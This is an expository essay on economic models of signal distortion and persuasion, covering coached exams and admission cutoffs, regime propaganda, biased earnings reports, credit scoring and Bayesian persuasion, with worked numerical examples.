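| Ability | Coaching | Expected score | Chance of a place | Chance if nobody could buy coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% | 1% |
| 30 | 5 | 35 | 6% | 6% |
| 40 | 15 | 55 | 50% | 22% |
| 55 | 10 | 65 | 78% | 65% |
| 70 | 5 | 75 | 94% | 94% |
| 85 | 0 | 85 | 100% | 100% |

Coaching bunches expected scores just above the cutoff. Candidates with abilities from 40 to 85 end up with expected scores from 55 to 85, so that range holds one and a half times as many people as it would without coaching. Those with abilities from 25 to 40 spread out over the 30 points below the cutoff, so that range holds half as many people as it would without coaching.

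### Why the officer settles on 55

The officer wants the cutoff to be the score at which a candidate's expected ability is 50. Candidates who score at the cutoff have bought 10 points of coaching on average. If she considered only that average, she would set the cutoff at 60, and half of the candidates would get in.

But she also has to account for their luck. A candidate can land on the cutoff because he expected to do better and had a bad day, or because he expected to do worse and had a good one. The two would be equally common without coaching, but bunching puts three times as many people just above the cutoff as just below it, so three-quarters of those who land on it had bad luck. On average, luck lowered their scores by 5 points. Someone who scores 55 therefore has an expected ability of 55 − 10 + 5 = 50, and she lets him in.

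At that cutoff, 55% of candidates get a place. The officer's beliefs still satisfy Bayes plausibility, as the average ability of each group shows:

| | Share admitted | Average ability of those admitted | Average ability of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can buy coaching | 50% | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Coaching, cutoff of 55 | 55% | 71.0 | 24.3 |

She correctly rates both groups lower than she would without coaching. Her average estimate is still 50 because more people are now in the better group. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda describe the distribution of her estimates as skewed, with the median above the mean.

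*The incumbency effects of signalling*, a companion paper by Caselli, Cunningham and colleagues (2014), applies the same reasoning to politicians who care only about clearing the hurdle for re-election. They cluster just above it, which gives incumbents an advantage even over equally good challengers. Its model has only three types of politician. Voters are indifferent about re-electing the middle type, so they put the hurdle halfway between the signals they expect from the low and high types, where it would be if politicians made no effort. The middle type makes the most effort, so it clears the hurdle more than half the time.

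### Whether the candidates come out ahead

In the example, coaching raises a candidate's chance of a place by 5 percentage points on average. It also costs him 0.05 on average, so the candidates as a group break even. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda prove that they always break even when the cost is a power function of the shift, such as its square or its cube. With other cost functions, they may gain or lose.

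This differs from the coaching that an officer can fully undo, where the candidate pays and gets nothing. It also means heavy spending on a signal isn't evidence that the spending fails. If the model is right and costs have roughly this shape, whoever spends a lot on re-election campaigns or exam preparation gets about as much back.

Individual candidates fare differently from the average. A candidate of ability 40 pays 0.25 and raises his chance from 22% to 50%, so he comes out slightly ahead. A candidate of ability 70 pays about 0.03 and has the same chance as before. He would prefer that coaching didn't exist, but if he stopped buying it while the cutoff stayed at 55, his chance would fall to 87.5%.

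Coaching leaves the officer worse off. Compared with admitting nobody, her decisions gain her an average of 11.75 points of ability per applicant without coaching and 11.56 with it. The loss is small, despite a fairly large change in who gets in, because most of the extra people she admits are close to the standard she wants.

### If the officer could commit to being tougher

Suppose the officer can announce a cutoff in advance and has to keep to it. If she raises it by a point, candidates aim a point higher and the whole pattern of coaching moves up with it, but their total spending on coaching stays the same.

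Her best cutoff is then 60, which admits half of the candidates and removes the advantage that coaching gave them. They still pay for the coaching, so they are worse off than if it didn't exist. The officer gains 11.69 points per applicant, more than at a cutoff of 55 but less than without coaching. A seminar abstract for a later version of the paper (Toulouse School of Economics, 2017) includes the same point, that distortion hurts the receiver even if she can commit.

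Without a binding promise, she wouldn't keep to the cutoff of 60. Once the scores are in, a candidate who scored 59 has an expected ability of nearly 55, and she would want to let him in. Candidates know this and aim lower. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda suggest that voters could make such a commitment through a supermajority rule, which re-elects an incumbent only if his vote share exceeds a fixed level above 50%, such as 55%.

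### Different cutoffs for different groups

Universities sometimes accept lower scores from students who had less help. In this model, that doesn't fully cancel the other students' advantage. Suppose a second group of candidates is just as able as the first but pays twice as much for coaching. The officer can tell the groups apart and sets the second group's cutoff at 52.5. She is treating the groups consistently, because the marginal student in each has an expected ability of 50. But 55% of the first group get in and only 52.5% of the second, because the second group bunches less. The students admitted from the second group are slightly better, with an average ability of 72.3 compared with 71.0 for the first.

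Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda see a sign of this in Britain, where privately educated students are more likely to get into leading universities but 5% less likely to earn a first-class degree there. This fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that universities don't discount private schooling enough and so admit weaker privately educated applicants at the margin. The prediction also assumes that the two groups start out equally able, which is hard to check.

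### How much depends on the assumptions

If ability clusters around some value, noise alone can change how many people get in. Noise pulls the officer's estimates towards the average, which helps weak candidates if the average candidate is good enough to admit. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda therefore assume that ability is uniformly distributed, so that every ability near the standard is equally common and any change in admissions comes from coaching. They also assume that the luckiest and unluckiest scores near the cutoff don't run into the ends of the ability scale, though they relax this in an appendix.

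This result depends on the noise being symmetric. In an earlier model by Matthews and Mirman, low prices kept rivals out of a market more often if the noise density was rising and less often if it was falling, and there was no general reason to expect either. With symmetric noise that is most often close to zero, the effect always favors the sender.

The cost of coaching also has to rise faster than its benefit as a candidate gets closer to the cutoff. Otherwise, some candidates would jump from no coaching to a lot of it, and the paper's method of solving the model would fail. This assumption rules out an exam without luck, which has many equilibria. It also limits how much coaching can raise admissions. If the cost is proportional to the square of the shift, the increase can never be more than 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%.

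### Many voters with different errors

*Manipulated Voters in Competitive Election Campaigns* (Aköz and Arbatlı, 2013) studies an election in which the voters are the receivers and the two candidates know which of them is closer to what voters want. Each candidate pays to shift a campaign signal in his own favor, and each voter sees the result with her own error. The voters are rational and have no initial bias towards either candidate.

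If both candidates found manipulation equally difficult, their efforts would cancel out. If one finds it easier, the signal is biased in his favor. Voters know the direction of the bias but underestimate its size, because they can't distinguish it from their own error. He can then win even though his opponent is closer to the voters, provided the difference isn't too large.

Aköz and Arbatlı find that voters with more accurate signals are easier to mislead. As the errors in voters' signals get smaller, the candidate with the lower manipulation cost wins in a wider range of cases. This is because when the signals are close together, a given shift moves more voters past the point where they change their vote.

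The result requires that errors differ between voters and that voters can't compare them perfectly. If voters could pool everything they had seen, the errors would average out, and voters would know the campaign signal exactly. Voters in this model don't care how others vote, so the result doesn't come from a wish to be on the winning side.

### A crowd deciding whether to revolt

People deciding whether to join an uprising care what others will do, because they may be arrested if it fails. In *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013), a regime falls only if enough citizens rise up against it. Each citizen has a noisy private signal of how large an uprising the regime could resist, and the regime can use propaganda to make itself look stronger. In an earlier draft, Edmond (2007) explains that the regime influences perfectly rational people by exploiting the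 differences in what they believe.

Kyriazis and Lou solve a more general version that also covers bank runs and currency attacks. In a simple case, a regime's strength is the largest share of citizens whose attack it can withstand, so a regime of strength 0.6 falls if more than 60% attack. A citizen who attacks gains 1 if the regime falls and pays a fixed cost either way. A surviving regime's payoff is its strength minus the share who attack and its spending on propaganda. Propaganda costs the regime 1 for each unit it adds to its apparent strength, and citizens start with no idea how strong the regime is.

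Without propaganda, each citizen attacks if his signal is below some cutoff. A citizen whose signal is exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether most people's signals are higher or lower than his, so he considers every size of attack equally likely. If toppling the regime takes more than 60% of citizens, he thinks there is a 40% chance that it will fall, so he is willing to attack only if the cost to him is 0.4 or less. In general, the weakest regime to survive has a strength of 1 minus the cost of attacking, however accurate the signals are.

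A regime that knows its own strength and can buy propaganda at a constant cost per unit either does nothing or raises its apparent strength to a particular point above the citizens' cutoff. All the regimes that do this look equally strong, so a citizen can't recover their true strength by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Propaganda that saves nobody

Kyriazis and Lou find that propaganda saves no regimes when the cost of attacking is low, saves some when the cost is intermediate, and doesn't occur when the cost is high.

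Suppose attacking costs only 0.1 and the signals have a standard deviation of 0.35. Citizens will attack even if they think the regime will probably survive, so the cutoff is high, at about 1.35. Regimes with strengths between about 0.98 and 1.53 all use propaganda to appear to have a strength of 1.53, which greatly reduces the attacks on them. But every regime stronger than 0.9 would have survived without propaganda, so these regimes use it only to make an uprising smaller. Regimes weaker than 0.9 are too far from the cutoff for propaganda to be worthwhile.

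The propaganda doesn't change what a citizen at the cutoff believes about his chances either. Regimes with a true strength close to 1.35 now produce that signal less often because they have moved away from it, while somewhat weaker ones produce it more often because they have moved closer. Kyriazis and Lou show that the two changes cancel exactly, so he is as likely as before to be facing a regime that will fall.

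At an attack cost of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.56, close to the strength of regimes that barely survive. Regimes between 0.46 and 0.79 all make themselves look like 0.79. Without propaganda, those below 0.6 would have fallen. The weakest survivor spends 0.34 on propaganda and faces an attack by 12% of citizens, which together use up its whole strength of 0.46. Weaker regimes give up and fall.

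This time the changes don't cancel. For that to happen, regimes below 0.46 would also have had to move closer to the cutoff, and they don't because they would fall anyway. A signal exactly at the cutoff is only 76% as common as it would be without propaganda. It is also worse news for the regime, since a larger share of the regimes that produce it are about to fall. Citizens allow for this by attacking after better signals, relative to the strength of the weakest survivor, than they otherwise would. That isn't enough to undo the propaganda, because most people facing a regime of strength 0.5 see signals well above the cutoff. They think it will probably survive, so they stay at home, which allows it to survive.

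If attacking costs 0.75 and the standard deviation is again 0.35, citizens attack only when the regime looks close to collapse. Propaganda cannot save regimes near that point, and stronger regimes already face attacks too small to be worth reducing, so no regime buys it. The boundaries between the three cases depend on the signals' accuracy. With a standard deviation of 0.2, some regimes would buy propaganda even at this cost of attacking.

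Propaganda can occur without saving any regime, but this seems to depend on even the first bit of it having a real cost. In April 2025, Kyriazis and Lou presented as a result that propaganda always saves some regimes if its cost starts at zero and rises gradually, but by July they listed this only as a conjecture. It is plausible, because a regime on the edge of survival would then always use at least a little propaganda. The cost of coaching in the exam model rises in this way.

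### Better signals and more signals

In the simple case above, the weakest regime to survive has these strengths:

| Cost of attacking | No propaganda | Standard deviation 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 65% | 39% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 58% | 46% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 24% | 19% | 4% |

More precise signals help the regime in every row. This agrees with Edmond, who finds that the regime is harder to overthrow if each signal is precise enough. Kyriazis and Lou prove that as the noise disappears, propaganda becomes fully effective, and a regime survives unless it would fall even if nobody attacked.

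In the last column, the regime keeps citizens from coordinating while hardly deceiving them about its strength. With an attack cost of 0.4, the weakest surviving regime has a strength of 5% and makes it appear to be 9%. Everyone knows that a tenth of the population could overthrow it. But when signals are this accurate, a shift of less than five points puts nearly everyone's signal above the cutoff, and only about 0.3% of citizens attack. The rest stay home because each expects the others to.

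Accurate signals can also make distortion more attractive when the audience is credulous. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model, citizens take their signals at face value, and the opposition uses more counter-propaganda when those signals are more precise. Shifting a signal is more worthwhile when it moves many people at once, whether or not they know about the shift.

Edmond separates the accuracy of each signal from the number of signals. More signals give citizens better information overall, but the regime must spend resources manipulating each one. This makes the regime easier to overthrow unless controlling many sources takes few more resources than controlling one, so a freer press does not necessarily help dictators.

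In the simple case, only the cost of propaganda multiplied by the standard deviation matters. Suppose attacking costs 0.4 and citizens have one source with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weakest regime that survives then has a strength of 30%. Four such sources halve the standard deviation of their average but quadruple the cost of shifting it, so the product doubles and the weakest survivor's strength rises to 46%. The regime would benefit from the extra sources only if the cost less than doubled. With sixteen sources, if the cost again rises in proportion to their number, propaganda is no longer worthwhile and every regime below 60% falls.

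## When distortion makes a signal less informative

The investors in Stein's model know how much managers care about the share price, so they can work out how much managers shifted from next year's earnings to this year's. Real investors often know less. They may not know how many shares a manager plans to sell, or how much his next job depends on this year's results. If they can't predict how much he shifted, they can't correct for it, and his report is less informative than an honest one would be.

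### A manager whose motives nobody knows

Fischer and Verrecchia published the standard model of this problem in 2000. A manager knows his company's value, v, and publishes a report, r = v + b, where b is the bias he adds. His payoff is xP − cb²/2, where P is the share price and x is his gain from each extra dollar in that price. Only he knows x, which is positive if he is about to sell shares and negative if he is about to receive stock options and wants a low price on the day the company sets their terms.

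Suppose the price rises by β for each extra point in the report. Another point of bias then gains the manager βx and costs him cb, so he stops at b = βx/c. His report is

r = v + βx/c

The second term has the same role as luck in the exam score, except that the market's own response determines its size.

Let v and x be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let c be 1. The report then has a variance of 1 + β², of which 1 comes from the company's value. As with the exam score, the best estimate of v is that share of the report:

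β = 1/(1 + β²), or β³ + β = 1

The solution is β ≈ 0.68. The market responds to a report of 1 with a price of 0.68, because the report might come from a company worth 1 whose manager doesn't care about the price, or from a company worth 0.32 whose manager has an x of 1. The market's average squared error is 1 − β, or about 0.32. The error would be 1 with no report and 0 with an honest one.

Investors can still remove the part of the bias they expect. If x averaged 2 instead of 0, they would subtract the average shift of 1.36 before pricing the shares, and their error would again be 0.32. But a manager with an x of only 1 would add 0.68 while investors subtracted 1.36, so his shares would sell for 0.47 less than if investors knew his motives.

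According to *Reporting Bias*, Nguyen's (2015) lecture slides on the paper, one of the paper's questions is how the option to bias a report affects the manager himself. The candidate who bought coaching got nothing for his money. Managers in the example with an average x of 0 do better, because each moves the price in the direction he prefers and the market can't tell which direction that is. On average, they gain 0.47 from moving the price, and biasing the report costs them 0.23. When x averages 2, the expected part of the shift again gains them nothing, and managers lose 0.70 on average.

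### Better-informed investors can mean more bias

The market's error depends on how much managers' motives vary:

| Standard deviation of x | Market's response, β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Halving the cost of bias has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation.

If a new rule made companies disclose how they pay their managers, investors would be less unsure about x, and reports would become more informative but also more biased. A manager with an x of 1 adds 0.68 to his report when the standard deviation is 1, but 0.85 when it is 1/2, because the price responds more to his report. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019) contrasts this with the case where investors learn more about the company itself. They then rely less on the manager's report, so he has less reason to bias it. The amount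 of bias in company reports is therefore a poor guide to how well they inform investors.

### Raising the stakes

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes the same problem more generally. Each person has a natural action, which is what he would do if nobody were judging him, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily he can do more. For an exam candidate, these might be the score he would get without coaching and his family's ability to pay for coaching. As the stakes rise, his score reveals more about his gaming ability and less about his natural action.

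In the manager's case, the report is the sum of two independent parts, so any variance that doesn't come from v comes from x. With a standard deviation of 1, the report resolves 68% of the uncertainty about the company's value and 32% of the uncertainty about the manager's motive. If the stakes double, both figures become 50%.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing someone's actions to more people can leave the original audience worse informed. If the manager cares about a second group of readers, such as lenders, as much as he cares about investors, his incentive to bias the report doubles, and the investors' error rises from 0.32 to 0.50.

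This seems to conflict with the Brazilian exam scores, which predicted college results better when the stakes were high. But if gaming ability also helps students in college, the part of the score that reveals this ability helps predict their results.

### Responding less on purpose

So far, the market has made the best use of each report after receiving it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) instead lets the receiver commit in advance to a response.

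The first case is a receiver who cannot commit to a value of β and keeps adjusting it to fit the latest data. Before reports affect anything, managers tell the truth, so she takes reports at face value and sets β to 1. Managers then start to bias their reports, and she lowers β to 0.5 to fit the new data. The bias falls, so she raises β to 0.8 after the next round, then moves to 0.61 and then 0.73. She eventually settles at 0.68, the value that best fits the data managers produce in response to it.

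She can do better by stopping short of that. With a response of β, her estimate is βv + β²x. It misses (1 − β) of the value and picks up β² of the motive, so her average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

This error is smallest, at about 0.29, when 2β³ + β = 1, which gives β ≈ 0.59. The table splits the error into the part that remains even if she makes the best use of the reports and the part that comes from using them less well.

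| Response, β | Error with the best use of the reports | Added error from her rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the first row, reports are perfectly honest because the receiver ignores them. In the last row, she takes them at face value and does no better than if she had never read them.

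A small cut in β from 0.68 helps because the rule is already the best use of the data, so changing it slightly loses very little, while the data improve noticeably. Reducing β to 0.63 lowers the first kind of error from 0.318 to 0.284 and adds only 0.010 of the second kind. Frankel and Kartik prove that, under their assumptions, the best response with commitment is always weaker than the one without it. If motives and values are uncorrelated, the reduction is at most about 21%.

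The receiver has to keep using 0.59 even though she will be tempted to change it. Once managers have responded to 0.59, the best estimate from their reports uses about 0.74, so she knows that a company with a good report is worth more than her estimate. The admissions officer who announced a cutoff of 60 faced a similar temptation.

A stock market can't make this kind of promise, because any trader who broke it would make money. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks that use credit data and colleges that use test scores. A search engine that dominates its market is better able to make such a promise, because website owners adjust to its ranking rule in particular. Frankel and Kartik suggest that it should give less weight to the parts of a page that owners can easily manipulate than its latest data would justify.

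### When a weaker response is the wrong advice

The advice to respond less assumes that the receiver cares only about the natural action. If she also cares about gaming ability, making people compete harder can give her better information. Frankel and Kartik consider a receiver who wants to match a weighted average of the two traits. When the traits are uncorrelated and the manipulability of the data is 1, as in the example, she should respond less than she would without commitment if gaming ability has a weight below 38%, and more if the weight is higher. A college that thinks exam preparation is a good test of diligence might therefore want to raise the exam's stakes. The advice can also reverse if the effort is valuable in itself, as when students learn something by studying for the test. If the receiver wants to spare people the effort of gaming, she has another reason to respond less.

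Even when a receiver should respond less than it would if it couldn't commit, its best response can be stronger than taking the data at face value. Suppose a sales platform gives more prominence to products with better ratings, and the sellers of worse products buy more fake reviews. In an extreme case, products of equal quality get equally many fakes, and a true gap of one star between two products appears as 1 − β/4 stars, where β is how strongly prominence responds to ratings. If the platform sets β to 2, the displayed gap is half a star, and doubling it recovers the true gap.

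Suppose fakes are slightly easier to buy and are very closely, but not perfectly, linked to quality. At a β of 2, the displayed gap is a little under half a star, so the platform wants to respond a little more strongly. Sellers of bad products then buy more fakes, the gap shrinks again, and the platform wants to respond more strongly still. The platform's response fits the data only when β is near 4, where all products have almost the same rating and the ratings are nearly useless. A platform that could commit to a response near 2 would rank products almost perfectly. Frankel and Kartik use this limiting case to show that the gain from commitment can be very large, even though it was small in the manager example.

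### A score that hides its ingredients

A receiver who can't commit may get help from whoever supplies her information. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an intermediary that combines several measures of a person into one score, as FICO does for American borrowers. A borrower can improve some of these measures without becoming more creditworthy, for example by spreading his spending over several cards so that he uses less of the limit on each. The lender sees only the score, and the intermediary wants her to judge the borrower accurately.

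Ball's main example has two measures, each equal to true creditworthiness plus an error. Creditworthiness and both errors have a variance of 1. Borrowers differ in how easily they can inflate each measure, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. A measure's weight is how much one more point on it adds to the lender's estimate.

| Arrangement | Weight on first measure | Weight on second measure | Average squared error |
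|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can inflate anything | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lender sees both measures | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The score puts less weight on the second measure to discourage borrowers from inflating it. To keep the score right on average, the intermediary has to put extra weight on the first. If the lender could see both measures after borrowers had responded to this score, she would want weights of about 0.335 and 0.289. She knows this, but she can't undo the weighting because any score could come from many combinations of the two measures, so the best she can do is follow the score.

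Hiding information from the lender therefore makes her decisions more accurate, but the improvement in this example is tiny. Inflation raises her error by 0.044, and the best score removes only about 1% of that increase. The method can't help the investors who read the manager's report, because there is only one measure, and a score that rises linearly with it reveals it completely.

Ball finds that the score reduces the weight most on measures that would be accurate without inflation but that some people can inflate much more easily than others. These aren't always the least reliable measures. If everyone could inflate a measure equally easily, the lender would subtract the shift as usual, and the score would not need to reduce that measure's weight.

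Ball points out that keeping the formula secret instead could make matters worse if borrowers guess differently about what counts, because their guesses would then be another hidden difference between them.

These results compare linear rules. Ball also constructs an equilibrium for a single measure in which the receiver accepts only two exact values and punishes anyone who reports another. When people's ability to distort varies enough, this equilibrium is more accurate than any linear rule, because which value a person chooses reveals something about their natural level. Ball doesn't think it is realistic, since it requires people to control their measure perfectly and the receiver to observe it without error.

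### A politician who wants people to be wrong

The manager's report is less informative because investors don't know his motives. *Creating confusion* (Edmond and Lu, 2021) shows that a sender can also make a signal less informative when everyone knows exactly what he wants. The politician in the paper wants citizens to make badly informed decisions rather than to think well of him, and he doesn't mind in which direction they go wrong.

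In a simple version, a policy's merit, θ, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the politician knows θ. Each citizen gets a signal s = θ + m + ε, where m is the politician's shift and ε is the citizen's own error, with variance 1/10. The citizen then chooses a level of support, a, for the policy and loses (a − θ)². The politician's payoff is the average of (a − θ)² over all citizens, minus a manipulation cost of cm².

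Without manipulation, a citizen would allow for her error by choosing 10/11 of her signal. If the policy's merit is 1.1, average support is then 1, which is slightly too low. The politician can widen this gap by pushing the signals down. If the merit is −1.1, average support is slightly too high, and he pushes the signals up. In both cases he moves them towards 0, which is what citizens expected before they saw any evidence. If citizens choose k times their signal, his best shift is m = −δθ, where

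δ = k(1 − k)/(c − k²)

A citizen's signal is now (1 − δ)θ + ε. She knows δ, so she can divide by 1 − δ to get θ + ε/(1 − δ). This is correct on average, so her beliefs are unbiased, as Bayes plausibility requires. But dividing also magnifies her error, because the politician has weakened the part of the signal that depends on the truth and left the noise as it was. If her signal had no error, she could recover θ exactly and the distortion would have no effect.

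### When confusion pays and when it backfires

The politician's gain depends on whether citizens also want to act alike. The table compares citizens who care only about the truth with citizens who put a weight of 3/4 on matching the average, as in Little's propaganda model. The second group's signals are four times as precise, with an error variance of 1/40, so both groups respond equally strongly to their signals and the politician chooses the same manipulation for both. The table reports errors and payoffs multiplied by 100.

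| Cost, c | Part of θ hidden, δ | Error, truth only | Politician's payoff | Error, matching | Politician's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation impossible | 0% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 5% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 9% | 10.7 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 91.3 | 18.0 | 85.4 | 12.1 |

When c falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the politician goes from hiding very little of the truth to hiding nearly all of it. A shift of m can add k²m² to the squared error and costs cm², so if k² were greater than c, he would gain from ever larger shifts. When citizens have precise signals and manipulation is slight, they respond almost one for one, so k is close to 1. This can't be an equilibrium once c drops below 1, and in the only equilibrium left, signals are so uninformative that citizens respond cautiously. *Creating confusion* finds such a threshold when the signals are precise enough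 before manipulation.

Edmond and Lu apply this to social media, which they assume gives people more precise information but also makes manipulation easier. People can end up much better or much worse informed, depending on how far c falls. If citizens care only about the truth, their signals have an error variance of 1/5, and c is 3, their error is about 18 on the table's scale. If social media then halves the variance and lowers c to 1.2, the error falls to 10.7. With the same halved variance but c at 0.9, it rises to 91.3.

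Manipulation backfires in the two middle rows for citizens who want to match each other. It makes their decisions worse, but not by enough to cover the politician's cost. These citizens already rely too little on their own signals, because they expect others to stay close to what everyone believed beforehand. This caution benefits the politician, but when he weakens the signals, citizens respond to them more strongly to compensate, which offsets some of their caution.

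He would still lose by simply stopping. If the cost of manipulation is 2 and citizens expect him to hide 5% of the truth, stopping would lower his payoff from 2.8 to 2.5, because citizens' stronger responses would bring them closer to the truth. If everyone knew he was unable to manipulate, he would get 2.9. An earlier version, Edmond and Lu (2018), concludes that he would want to invest in ways to prevent himself from manipulating. One way might be to give an independent office control of official statistics. Below the threshold, he would not want such an office, although citizens need it most there.

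The backfiring result holds only if citizens strongly want to match each other, manipulation is fairly costly, and the politician values citizens' mistakes in either direction. If he only wanted more support for the policy, citizens could undo his shift as usual.

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023), in *Bayesian Doublespeak*, study a sender who may similarly want to mislead, but who uses cheap talk and whose receivers don't know whether he wants them to be right. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and a well-meaning sender's messages are correct 70% of the time. A hostile sender can copy the pattern of messages that a well-meaning one would produce if the truth were the opposite. After thousands of messages, 70% of which say the policy is good, a receiver knows only that either the policy is good and the sender means well, or it is bad and he doesn't. If she initially thought it 80%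 likely that he meant well, she ends up 80% sure that the policy is good. A receiver who started at 40% ends up 40% sure, and further messages won't bring their beliefs any closer together.

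## Distorting and replacing a signal compared on one decision

Edmond and Lu's politician cannot bind himself to leave the signal alone, and neither could the exam candidate or Stein's managers. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* lets the sender make binding promises and takes away the receiver's own signal, so she sees only the signal he designs. He can then change a rational receiver's decision without spending anything on distortion, even though she knows exactly what he is doing.

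### A prosecutor who designs the investigation

In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. The prosecutor and the judge both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order before he knows whether the defendant is guilty, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

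Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven innocent ones. For 100 defendants, this gives:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Chance of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
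| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 1/2 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of them even though she knows only 30 are guilty. She has no better option, because a defendant with a bad result is as likely to be guilty as innocent. (The paper assumes she sides with the prosecutor when she is indifferent.) She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation is worth nothing to her.

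Bayes plausibility requires the judge's beliefs to average 0.3, the prior. She convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, so the prosecutor can get at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants convicted. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rationality imposes no other limit, because some investigation can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior.

This lets us find the best investigation by plotting the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. If an investigation leads to one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between those two points on the graph. The line from a belief of 0 to a belief of 0.5 has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. In general, the most a sender can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve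 that is nowhere below his payoff graph.

In the solution, the judge acquits only when she is certain that the defendant is innocent, since any remaining chance of guilt could have been used to convict another defendant. When she convicts, she is only just persuaded to do so.

Designing the evidence doesn't always help the prosecutor. If his payoff rose in proportion to the judge's belief, every investigation would give him the same average payoff. If the judge initially thought there was a 60% chance of guilt, she would convict everyone without an investigation, and he would prefer not to have one.

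### What the prosecutor has to promise

If the prosecutor could report any result he liked, his report would be cheap talk and the judge would acquit everyone. He therefore needs to be unable to change or hide the result once he has it.

Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is a reasonable approximation in several settings. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and prosecutors would disclose evidence against the accused without being required to. Schools set grading policies before grading students. Leading medical journals publish a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test lets customers see both the test and the result.

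The sender can also withhold results without changing the outcome if he can't make false claims and the receiver knows which test he ran, because she will treat silence as bad news. It is more of a problem if he can run tests she doesn't know about, as when a prosecutor keeps ordering forensic tests until one points to guilt. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who can privately run extra experiments after a public one and disclose only the results he likes. He can't get his commitment payoff if he could benefit from selective disclosure after running his ideal public experiment and the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments he can run.

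Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication with the same rational receiver would gain the sender more than this solution, so it is a useful upper limit even for a sender who can't commit.

### A regulator and an inventor

The prosecutor's problem and the coached exam are hard to compare because they involve different decisions. The example below is constructed for the comparison and doesn't come from any of the papers.

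An inventor wants a regulator to approve a device. Its quality, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator gains θ − 3/4 if she approves it and nothing if she rejects it, so she approves if its expected quality is at least 3/4. Approval is worth 1 to the inventor whatever the quality. With no information, the regulator expects a quality of 1/2 and rejects the device.

Suppose she has a machine that measures quality exactly. She approves the best quarter of devices and gains an average of 1/8 on each, or 1/32 per device she considers.

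If the inventor has no machine but can design a public trial whose result he has to publish, he chooses one that shows only whether quality is at least 1/2. Devices that pass have an average quality of 3/4, so she approves all of them, half of the total. Her gains on the approved devices above 3/4 cancel her losses on those below it. No trial could get him more approvals, because the top half is the largest group of devices with an average quality of 3/4.

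If she has only his word, he says that every device is good. She ignores him and approves none.

In the next case, she has the machine again, but the inventor can tune the device to raise its reading. He knows the device's quality, and each unit he adds to the reading costs him 4. She sees the reading but not the tuning. Approval is worth 1 to him, so he will add at most 1/4.

If she approves readings of k or more, he tunes every device with quality between k − 1/4 and k so that it reads exactly k. The devices that read k then have an average quality of k − 1/8. She is willing to approve them only if that average is at least 3/4, so k must be at least 7/8.

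At a cutoff of 7/8, all devices with quality from 5/8 to 7/8 read 7/8. Better devices show their true quality, and worse ones aren't worth tuning. If she unexpectedly saw a reading of 0.8, she would assume the device had been tuned and its quality was below 3/4, so she would reject it. She approves 3/8 of all devices, breaks even on those that read 7/8, and gains 3/128 overall from the better ones. The inventor spends 1/8 on average, which leaves him with 1/4, the same as if tuning were impossible.

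This is his best equilibrium with a fixed cutoff. The cutoff could be anywhere from 7/8 to 1. At a cutoff of 1, he would tune every device above 3/4 until it read 1. She would approve the same devices she would have approved with undistorted readings and gain the full 1/32, while he would still spend 1/8 and keep only 1/8.

If tuning costs only 2 per unit, he is willing to add up to 1/2. The lowest cutoff she can accept is then 1, and every device in the top half reads 1.

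He might also have to tune the device before he knows its quality, like the government in Little's propaganda model. At a constant cost of 4 per unit, he wouldn't tune it at all, because another unit of tuning would raise his chance of approval by at most one unit. With a rising cost of 2m² for a shift of m, he adds 1/4. She subtracts 1/4 and approves the same devices as before.

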